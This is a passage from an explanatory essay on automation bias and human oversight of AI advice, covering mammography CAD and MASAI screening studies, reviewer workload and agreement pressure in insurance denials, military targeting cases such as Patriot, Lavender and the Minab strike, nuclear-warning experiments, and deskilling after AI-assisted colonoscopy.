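- The recall rate is the share of all women whom the radiologist recalls: 94 ÷ 1,000 = 9.4 per cent.

Overall accuracy would mean little here, because a radiologist who recalled nobody would be right 99.5 per cent of the time.

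### A second look that was only meant to add

Computer-aided detection (CAD) was designed as a second look. The radiologist examines the mammogram unaided, then looks at the areas the software has marked and decides whether any need further tests. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, explain that the software was meant to help radiologists notice suspicious areas, not interpret them. Radiologists could therefore add findings after seeing the marks, but they were not supposed to drop any they had already made, even if the software had not marked them.

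If radiologists followed this procedure exactly, CAD could not lower their sensitivity, because they would recall every woman they would have recalled without it, plus a few more. Specificity could fall, because some of the extra recalls would be false alarms. A drop in sensitivity would suggest that radiologists were searching less carefully because they expected the marks to help, or were dismissing findings the software had not marked.

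The FDA approved CAD for mammography in 1998, but by 2001 US radiologists used it for fewer than 5 per cent of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans, increased its payment for CAD. By 2008 radiologists were using it for 74 per cent of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). In a large US research network, the share of screening mammograms that were digital and read with CAD rose from 5 per cent in 2003 to 83 per cent in 2012. Medicare paid about $7 per examination for CAD and many private insurers paid over $20, a total of more than $400 million a year.

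### Results in ordinary practice

Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) used records of 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three US states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) during that time, so the researchers could compare those facilities' results before and after. Lehman and colleagues later compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Of the 271 radiologists in that study, 107 had read mammograms both with and without CAD.

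| Comparison | Sensitivity without CAD | Sensitivity with CAD | Specificity without CAD | Specificity with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton and colleagues, seven facilities before and after adoption | 80.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Lehman and colleagues, all radiologists | 87.3% | 85.3% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Lehman and colleagues, the 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 89.6% | 83.3% | 89.6% | 90.7% |

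In Fenton and colleagues' study, the fall in specificity was too large to be chance, but the rise in sensitivity could have been. After computer-aided detection (CAD) was adopted, the recall rate rose from 10.1 to 13.2 per cent and biopsies rose by about 20 per cent. Radiologists found 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, up from 4.15. The researchers estimated that finding one extra cancer with CAD meant recalling about 157 more women and performing 15 more biopsies.

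These results are compatible with radiologists using CAD as intended, since they added findings, though most of those were false alarms. But only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, too few to measure a small change in sensitivity. The facilities had used CAD for just 18 months on average, so radiologists may still have been learning to use it.

Lehman and colleagues addressed both problems with a much larger sample and a separate analysis that left out each radiologist's first year with CAD. They still found no benefit. Specificity was no longer lower with CAD, perhaps because radiologists had learned to dismiss false marks, but the cancer detection rate was 4.1 per 1,000 both with and without it.

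The result for the 107 radiologists is more worrying because their sensitivity was about six percentage points lower when they used CAD than when they did not. That should not happen if they use CAD only to add findings. However, the evidence is fairly weak. The odds ratio was 0.53, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.97, which barely excludes no effect. Half of these radiologists used CAD for at least 93 per cent of their mammograms, so there were few unaided readings for comparison. At the cancer rate in the study's other unaided mammograms, those readings would include only a little over 200 cancers. Radiologists may also have used CAD for harder cases. Lehman and colleagues urged caution about this result.

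Some field evidence favoured CAD. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports that Gromet (2008) found higher sensitivity when a single radiologist used CAD, with only a small increase in recalls. That study relied on historical comparisons, so other changes over time could have contributed. Lehman and colleagues report that a 2008 meta-analysis of ten studies found that CAD significantly increased recalls but did not significantly improve cancer detection. By 2015 Fenton was calling for Medicare to stop paying for CAD, in a commentary that The Hospitalist adapted as *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*.

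### Why the early studies promised more

Many early studies tested whether CAD could mark known cancers on selected mammograms. The software often could, but this does not show that a radiologist will act on the mark.

Other studies did include radiologists. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms, including 31 from women with interval cancers. These cancers appear between screening rounds, after a mammogram that radiologists judged normal. With CAD, they identified the cancer in 42 per cent of readings, compared with 32 per cent without it. They also recalled 24 per cent of the cases without cancer, up from 17 per cent.

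About a quarter of the cases in that test had cancer, compared with roughly 5 in 1,000 in ordinary screening, so a radiologist in a clinic sees many false marks for every useful one. Lehman and colleagues calculated that if CAD raised sensitivity by 20 per cent, the most optimistic estimate, radiologists would find about one extra cancer per 1,000 women. To find it, they would have to pick out one useful mark among 2,000 to 4,000 false ones. A radiologist who has learned that marks are nearly always false may dismiss that one too. Radiologists also miss many cancers because they see the abnormality but judge it harmless, and a mark on the same spot gives them little new information.

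Another common study design could not detect reliance. The radiologist recorded a decision, immediately looked at CAD's marks and then recorded a second decision. Researchers could count the cancers added in the second step. But if radiologists searched less carefully in the first step because they knew CAD would follow, the study had no independent reading to show what they missed.

### What happens when the software misses a cancer

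Alberdi and colleagues designed an experiment around CAD's mistakes. An earlier British trial had found that CAD had no significant effect on readers' average sensitivity or specificity. The researchers asked 20 readers from that trial to examine 60 new cases, 30 of them cancers, with CAD's output. CAD had placed no marks on nine of the cancers and had marked only the wrong areas on another 11. When the readers did surprisingly badly, the researchers asked 19 other readers to examine the same cases without CAD.

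| Type of case | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, only the wrong areas marked | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, some marks | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The unmarked cancers were hard to see even without CAD, but readers who had CAD were less than half as likely to recall them. Experienced readers later judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms. With those six excluded, readers recalled 33 per cent of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54 per cent without it, still a large difference.

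The readers seem to have taken a lack of marks as reassurance. This helped them with healthy women and hurt them when CAD had missed a cancer. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have stopped searching too soon, or may have noticed something suspicious and then decided it was harmless because CAD had not marked it. In the second case, readers would have been using a detection aid as a diagnostic one.

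The readers were not necessarily careless to rely on CAD. Doing so had worked reasonably well in the earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases had only one or two unmarked cancers alongside six to 11 unmarked healthy cases. It became dangerous with the new set, where nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. Nobody had warned the readers that CAD would perform so much worse, and some did not notice. Of the ten who completed a questionnaire afterwards, four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before.

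The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, and CAD failed on two-thirds of the cancers in the experiment, far more than it would in a clinic. But other experiments have found the same pattern. *The message matters* reports that people miss more cancers when CAD fails to highlight them than when they have no CAD at all. Lehman and colleagues also cite a large study in which radiologists were less likely to judge some visible abnormalities suspicious if CAD had not marked them.

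Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, found that computer-aided detection helped weaker readers with easier cancers but hindered the strongest readers with difficult ones. A clinic that looked only at average sensitivity could miss the decline in performance among its best readers.

Looking at the image before seeing the marks may reduce reliance on them. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed fewer targets overall when they searched first and then saw CAD's marks than when the marks were there from the start. False alarms did not increase. But telling readers to search first may not be enough, because the readers in the earlier British trial and the participants in Alberdi and colleagues' study were given that instruction.

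### Experience did not prevent reliance on wrong scores

CAD's marks left the interpretation to the radiologist, but newer software can also suggest how suspicious a mammogram is. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, covers an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how such suggestions affected 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from negative to highly suspicious. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten of these suggested ratings were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

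The least experienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggested rating was correct, but only 19.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The figures fell from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent for the most experienced. Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, cites this finding as a reason to question whether people and AI reliably catch each other's mistakes.

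As in the Pakistani trial, part of the gap probably reflects the benefit of correct advice. A wrong category also doesn't always change what happens to the patient. Radiologists normally don't recall patients rated either "negative" or "benign", for instance. Still, the experiment shows that a single suggested answer can strongly influence an expert who can see the whole image.

Advice can also make people more confident without making them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists could revise their ratings and their confidence after seeing AI output. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

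### From second look to triage

Modern systems have done much better than CAD in screening programmes. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas, much as CAD had done.

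In the final results, published in January 2026, sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent with standard screening, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload was 44 per cent lower in the AI group.

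There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, a 12 per cent lower rate with AI. This difference could easily be chance, as the confidence interval runs from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent. MASAI therefore shows that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

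The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. In groups of about 53,000 women, that is roughly 75 extra cancers, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might have appeared after the two-year follow-up, and others might never have caused harm. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. MASAI has not yet shown whether AI-supported screening reduces deaths.

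Germany's PRAIM study, published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, examined AI in a programme that requires two independent readers. The software labelled some mammograms as normal and alerted radiologists when they had judged a mammogram normal that it rated highly suspicious. The alert followed the radiologist's own judgement, as CAD's marks were meant to, but appeared only when the software's rating contradicted that judgement. Radiologists using AI found more cancers without recalling more women. They chose whether to use it, so statistical adjustment may not have removed every difference between the women screened with AI and those screened without it.

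MASAI succeeded with software that had a larger role than CAD. CAD gave radiologists extra information to consider, whereas MASAI's scores determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram. The number of readings fell by 44 per cent, from two per mammogram to about 1.12, so roughly one in eight mammograms received a second reading. A radiologist still decided whether to recall each woman, but nobody had to approve giving a mammogram only one reader.

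This matters most when the software gives a low score to a cancer. *Performance across different versions* tested the version used in MASAI on past mammograms. That version gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0 per cent of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, the mammograms for more than half of those interval cancers would have gone to a single radiologist, who might have found the low score reassuring. A second reader might not have found the cancers either, since radiologists had already missed them once. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening but did no better on interval cancers.

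The idea of replacing a second reader with software predates modern AI. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a British trial involving 31,057 women, tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers. The cancer detection rates were almost the same, though CAD led to slightly more recalls. So despite its poor results in the US, CAD could be useful as a replacement for a second reader.

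AI can also add to the existing human checks. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI acted as a third reader and the two radiologists could not see its results. If the AI score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. The software could not influence the first two readings, but this arrangement does not reduce the radiologists' reading work.

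### How far the findings apply elsewhere

These studies show that software can influence a person's judgement even when that person makes the final decision. In experiments, CAD reduced detection of the cancers it missed, even though radiologists were supposed to use it only to add findings. MASAI is no reason to dismiss this problem, because it compared AI-supported screening as a whole with standard screening and did not measure how often radiologists caught the software's mistakes. Its good results could have come from better software, careful radiologists or both.

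The field studies of CAD provide weaker evidence about reliance than the experiments do. Fenton, Lehman and their colleagues did not assign CAD at random, so differences between clinics or patients may explain some of their results. A clinic could also charge for CAD even if its radiologists gave the marks little attention, so widespread use was not evidence of widespread reliance. Some radiologists discount AI advice and others follow it too closely, and a study that records only whether CAD was available cannot distinguish the two groups.

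CAD's false marks also make its results hard to apply to modern AI. Radiologists had good reason to ignore most marks, and might be more willing to trust an accurate system that rarely raised false alarms. That trust could improve average results but make the system's remaining mistakes harder to catch. MASAI's benefits may not transfer easily either. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, has shown an increase in cancer detection.

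Screening is also an unusually favourable setting for human review. The radiologist is a specialist who answers much the same question each time and rarely has to decide within minutes. Reliance could be worse for a military officer with only minutes to assess a missile warning.

Researchers could study CAD's effects because registries recorded cancers that radiologists had missed. Even so, Fenton and colleagues published their results nine years after the FDA approved CAD, and Lehman and colleagues published theirs 17 years after, by which time most US screening used CAD. An organisation without a comparable record of missed problems could use an advisory system for even longer without learning whether its reviewers were catching the system's mistakes.

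## Workload, time pressure and institutional pressure to agree

Radiologists in a screening programme have time to look at every image, but many other reviewers, however careful, don't have time to look properly at every recommendation.

Suppose a reviewer receives 400 recommendations in an eight-hour shift. That leaves 72 seconds for each, without breaks. If an independent check takes ten minutes, the reviewer can check at most 48 recommendations, or 12 per cent, and has no time for the other 352. With the same catch rates as in the earlier example of doctors and supporting studies, 60 per cent with a check and 10 per cent without, the reviewer catches 16 per cent of errors. Choosing the right 48 would raise that figure, but if the reviewer chooses them by the software's own confidence score, the errors with the highest scores will go unchecked.

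The software often creates the shortage of review time. Suppose one person used to decide 40 cases a day, at 12 minutes each. Once software drafts an answer in seconds, the employer can send that person ten times as many. Deciding 400 cases by hand would take 80 hours, and checking 400 recommendations for ten minutes each would take almost 67. Full review would save only a sixth of the labour, and the employer would need nine people on the shift. Keeping one person on the job saves far more, but nearly all of the extra saving comes from review that no longer happens.

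### How agreement becomes the default

Employers can also discourage disagreement, sometimes without intending to. The most direct way is to set a target for how often reviewers agree with the software. If reviewers may disagree with it in no more than 1 per cent of cases, and it is wrong in 5 per cent, they can correct at most a fifth of its errors, however much time or training they have.

Paperwork has a similar effect when reviewers must give written reasons only for rejecting the AI's recommendation. If accepting takes one click and rejecting takes a five-minute note, a reviewer with 72 seconds per case uses up the time for about four other cases with each rejection. The note may be useful, since it discourages careless overrides and leaves a record. Requiring reasons for a random sample of acceptances as well would keep that record without making agreement the easier choice.

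Blame matters too. A reviewer who overrides good advice has made a personal mistake, while one who accepts bad advice made the same mistake as the software. Let *p* be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, *A* the blame for wrongly accepting it and *O* the blame for wrongly overriding it. A reviewer who only wants to avoid blame will override when

*pA* > (1 − *p*)*O*

If *O* is nine times *A*, the reviewer must be more than 90 per cent sure that the advice is wrong before rejecting it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. Clicking "accept" probably feels more like inaction than overriding does. The bias might favour overriding in a nuclear crisis, where accepting a recommendation could mean launching missiles.

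All these pressures make reviewers agree with the AI more often, which managers may take as proof that the reviewers add little. If managers then cut staff, the remaining reviewers have less time and agree even more often.

### Insurance denials

US health insurers offer the best-documented civilian examples. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PXDX, which compared the code for a patient's test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. When the codes didn't match, the system passed the claim to a company doctor to deny. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 50,000 hours if they had spent ten minutes on each claim.

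Cigna replied that PXDX was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it denied nobody treatment because it applied to claims for care that patients had already received. Patients could still get a bill for that care. The software's simplicity makes the case more telling, because doctors needed only a procedure that let them sign many denials at once to approve its output in bulk, without a persuasive explanation from a language model.

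At naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, staff had a target that pushed them to agree with an algorithm. The algorithm, nH Predict, estimated how long patients in private Medicare plans would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. STAT reported in 2023 that managers wanted staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the algorithm's prediction, and that employees who missed the target risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to the average across a caseload, staff could give one patient more time only by giving another less.

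UnitedHealth says it doesn't use the tool to make coverage decisions, only to help plan care. Patients' families sued in November 2023, alleging that the tool has an error rate above 90 per cent because patients win more than nine in ten appeals against its denials. That inference is weak because, by the lawsuit's own account, only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal, and those with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to do so. The low appeal rate is also a problem, because it means almost nobody outside the company examines a denial.

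In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The contract claim relies on plan documents that promised decisions by clinical staff and physicians. The ruling let the families look for evidence but did not settle whether nH Predict had in practice made the decisions to deny.

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other competent health professional may make those decisions, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Insurers that use such software must also base its output on the individual patient, not only on group data, and must let state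 regulators inspect it.

SB 1120 therefore requires the review to take place, whereas the FDA's exemption requires only that software make one possible. A doctor who signs 50 denials without opening a file has clearly not complied. But the law sets no minimum review time or caseload limit, and it doesn't forbid targets for agreement with the software. A doctor who opens each file for a minute might satisfy its wording. It also has little force over private Medicare plans like those in the naviHealth case, because federal law overrides most state regulation of them. Federal rules in force since 2024 require those plans to base their decisions on the individual patient's circumstances.

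### Patriot and Lavender

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 had about a minute to decide. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy Hornet that the system had misidentified as a missile, killing the pilot. A US Defense Science Board task force later noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. The army had prepared its crews for heavy missile attacks, in which hesitation could be fatal. Over Iraq almost everything in the sky was friendly, so the habit of firing quickly put coalition pilots at risk to protect crews from missiles that were rare.

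Review times are much less certain for Lavender, an Israeli system that rates how likely people in Gaza are to belong to an armed group. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that reviewers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was male, although the army believed the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

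Kahn and colleagues think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that the important factor was how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept. Two sources cited in Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* said that, at the start of the war, the army dropped a rule requiring two pieces of intelligence from people to validate a Lavender prediction.

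The two accounts draw on reporting by the Washington Post, and they are compatible. Reviewers may have had more than seconds but needed less evidence. Even the officer who described 20-second reviews told +972 that he handled "dozens" of targets a day. An eight-hour shift has room for 48 ten-minute checks, so if his account is accurate, reviews may have been short because the rule required little evidence rather than because reviewers lacked time.

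### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The US has not publicly accepted responsibility. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. In October, Pentagon officials were planning to hold the investigators' report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

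The central error was an outdated record in the main US targeting database, which still listed the school as a military site. The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground for years. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system with no connection to the targeting database.

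The outdated record then went into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for planning and coordinating operations, and the school was among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and that some staff relied on it too heavily. Some expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

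If the officials are right, this was an omission error, in which people took the lack of a warning to mean that somebody or something had checked. That differs from the claim that an AI system chose the school, which the available reporting doesn't establish, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, has said that people kept the final authority over targets. Former military officials quoted in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) blamed "humans — not AI", because people had supplied the stale data. Both explanations can be true, since people left the mistake in the record and other people may have relied on software to find it.

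The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials said the order for such a large opening attack had left less time to finalise them. Earlier, Defense Secretary Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, which cut Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody has reported that AI was the reason for those cuts. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week would have had 2.4 minutes for each, compared with 24 minutes if ten people had split the work. But planners didn't involve the team, and officials were unsure whether its review would have raised doubts about the school.

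United Nations investigators concluded in September that the US had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" the target. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some. The function is useful, but it gives staff more reason to assume that a target without a flag is sound.

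### Experiments with soldiers and simulated nuclear warnings

Military training might help people resist bad advice even when they must decide quickly. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, the same timed aircraft-identification task that Horowitz and Kahn had given the public. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public group.

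Those shares seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. The researchers estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds. The cadets' training is a plausible reason, but the study could not rule out the effect of other differences between the groups, and the public had taken the test three years earlier. The cadets had no queue of other cases and no commander who wanted them to agree.

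A small experiment on nuclear warning found much greater reliance. Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* summarises an undergraduate thesis in which 113 people each judged five imaginary crises between the US and North Korea. In each crisis, participants saw 25 warning indicators and had 105 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw what they believed was an AI's risk assessment. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched.

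In the fifth crisis the indicators suggested little danger, but the supposed AI put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| Group | Share who launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% |
| AI that had made one obvious error in the first four | 9.1% |

The assessment used only the 25 indicators that participants could already see, so it gave them no new facts. But they had only 105 seconds, or about four seconds per indicator, and adopting the AI's conclusion was much quicker than reaching their own. Seeing one earlier failure apparently removed the effect. That is encouraging for training, but participants had seen the failure minutes before, and real operators may go years without seeing one.

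The groups were so small that a handful of decisions produced the difference. The percentages are consistent with 11 launches among 35 people with the reliable AI and 3 among 34 people without advice. About two-thirds of participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and none faced real consequences. Tao also notes that no group received the same assessment from a human expert, who might have been just as persuasive. The experiment shows that the mechanism can operate in a nuclear scenario, but not how often trained officers or a president would give way.

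### When the whole decision takes minutes

Hiring more reviewers solves the workload problem in the opening example, because nine people can share 400 cases, but it doesn't add time when a single case is urgent. A missile launched from Russia can reach the US in about 30 minutes, and warning crews must detect it, assess it and alert the president before any decision. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide. More people could complete a ten-minute check in six minutes only if they could divide it into parts and work on them at the same time.

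Faster warning analysis may not leave more time for judgement, because leaders can use the saved minutes for other things. In Iran, faster preparation coincided with an order to hit more than 1,000 targets in a day. In a nuclear crisis, the saved time would help a president only if the military used it for another check rather than planning for an even later warning.

Software can shape the warning that prompts a decision about a nuclear strike, even if no leader consults an AI about the decision itself. Some analysts think the danger from AI is remote. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the use of nuclear weapons will always come down to politics, and that a leader would be very unlikely to consult an AI about a strike. That may be right about the final decision. But *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) points out that the Soviet warning system in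 1983 showed Stanislav Petrov the words "launch" and "missile strike" when its sensors had measured only a flash. When there is no time for a long review, a plainer label such as "flash" may help more than a promise of human control, because it makes the warning quicker to check.

### Whether oversight rules make matters worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required. He also argued that the policies do harm because a promise of oversight makes faulty or controversial systems acceptable to the public. An agency can then adopt a system without showing that it works, and the vendor can blame the person who made the final decision.

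That person may also take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone", because the operator of an automated system takes the blame and protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. After the Three Mile Island accident, one of her cases, many people blamed the operators, although a misleading light on their panel had suggested that an open valve was shut. An insurance doctor with a quota, or an officer with 1,000 targets, could be in the same position. Blaming them might make their successors more careful, but those successors would have no more time than they did.

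The best reply is that a weak reviewer is better than none. The reviewer in the opening example catches only 16 per cent of errors, but without a reviewer the figure is zero. A promise that a person will decide also gives people something to enforce, as the naviHealth patients found when their contract claim survived. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that work on oversight focuses on the professional who uses the system and neglects whether the person affected can question the result. A named decision-maker at least gives that person someone to challenge, though few people do.

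This reply works if the organisation would have used the software anyway. Green objects that it often would not have, because the promise of oversight made the software acceptable. Who is right will vary from case to case, but Green's remedy applies either way. He would have agencies produce evidence, before they adopt a system, that people can oversee it as the policy assumes, and then submit the plan to public review. An agency that expected one reviewer to check 400 cases a day for ten minutes each could not produce that evidence. Under a law like SB 1120, an insurer could start with the same staffing, and a regulator would have to discover the problem afterwards.

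## Losing the ability to decide without the system

More staff and more time help only if the reviewers could do the job without the system. People who use a good advisory system every day get little practice at deciding alone, and after some years their employer may have nobody left who can decide without it, even if no one ever gave the system any authority.

Losing the ability to decide unaided matters because a reviewer who rejects advice usually has to supply another answer. Suppose a recommendation looks odd, and the reviewer thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of being right. A reviewer who gets such cases right 80 per cent of the time without the system should override it. If lack of practice has cut that figure to 50 per cent, the reviewer should follow the advice despite the doubt, even though the advisory-only rule still permits a refusal.

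### The hardest cases and the least practice

Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial control rooms in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever tasks they can and leave the rest to the operators. The operators then watch a process that mostly runs itself and take over when it goes wrong, which is when the work is hardest and they have had little practice for it.

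Physical skills fade without use, especially judging when and how much to adjust, so a former expert who takes over may make the process swing back and forth around its target. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators who have only been watching also lack a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Someone who must step in suddenly can't do that, however skilled they are.

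People can lose the ability to decide without a system even when it only advises them. Bainbridge wrote that operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than those who work out the steps themselves, and get no practice in being "intelligent". She also reported a concern that later supervisors of automated plants would never have run them by hand, as the first supervisors usually had.

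### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, in late 2021. The AI marks possible polyps on the screen. Because the clinics were in a trial, the software was on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The study excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the change, so that doctors could get used to the software.

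The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. The rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the drop. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

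That experience makes it unlikely that the doctors forgot how to recognise a polyp within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to the software became less motivated and less focused when it was off. If so, the study shows a change in attention, which might recover faster than a lost skill, although the result is the same for a patient examined without the software.

The software may also not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Hurried doctors find fewer adenomas, and the study had no data on how long each inspection took. The patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. The clinic with the highest initial detection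 rate, 39.7 per cent, had the largest fall, perhaps partly because its first period was unusually good. However, the rate fell at all four clinics. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the missed growths may mostly have been less dangerous, though advanced adenomas were too rare for a firm conclusion.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title, offer a more favourable reading, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can rely on software to spot polyps may put their effort into exposing more of the bowel wall or judging which growths matter. The letter argues that this becomes unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the software is absent or wrong. It's a reasonable account of how doctors might work with AI, but a lower detection rate on "off" days suggests that these clinics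 had not preserved enough. An editorial on a different study, by Okumura and colleagues, also takes a more optimistic view, as its title shows: *Long-term learning and not deskilling*.

If the fall is real, a trial that compares AI with unaided doctors may exaggerate what the AI adds when those doctors have come to rely on it. In the Polish clinics, the detection rate was 28.4 per cent before doctors had the software. Afterwards it was 25.3 per cent with AI and 22.4 per cent without it, so even with AI the rate was lower than it had been before the software was introduced.

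### What pilots keep and what they lose

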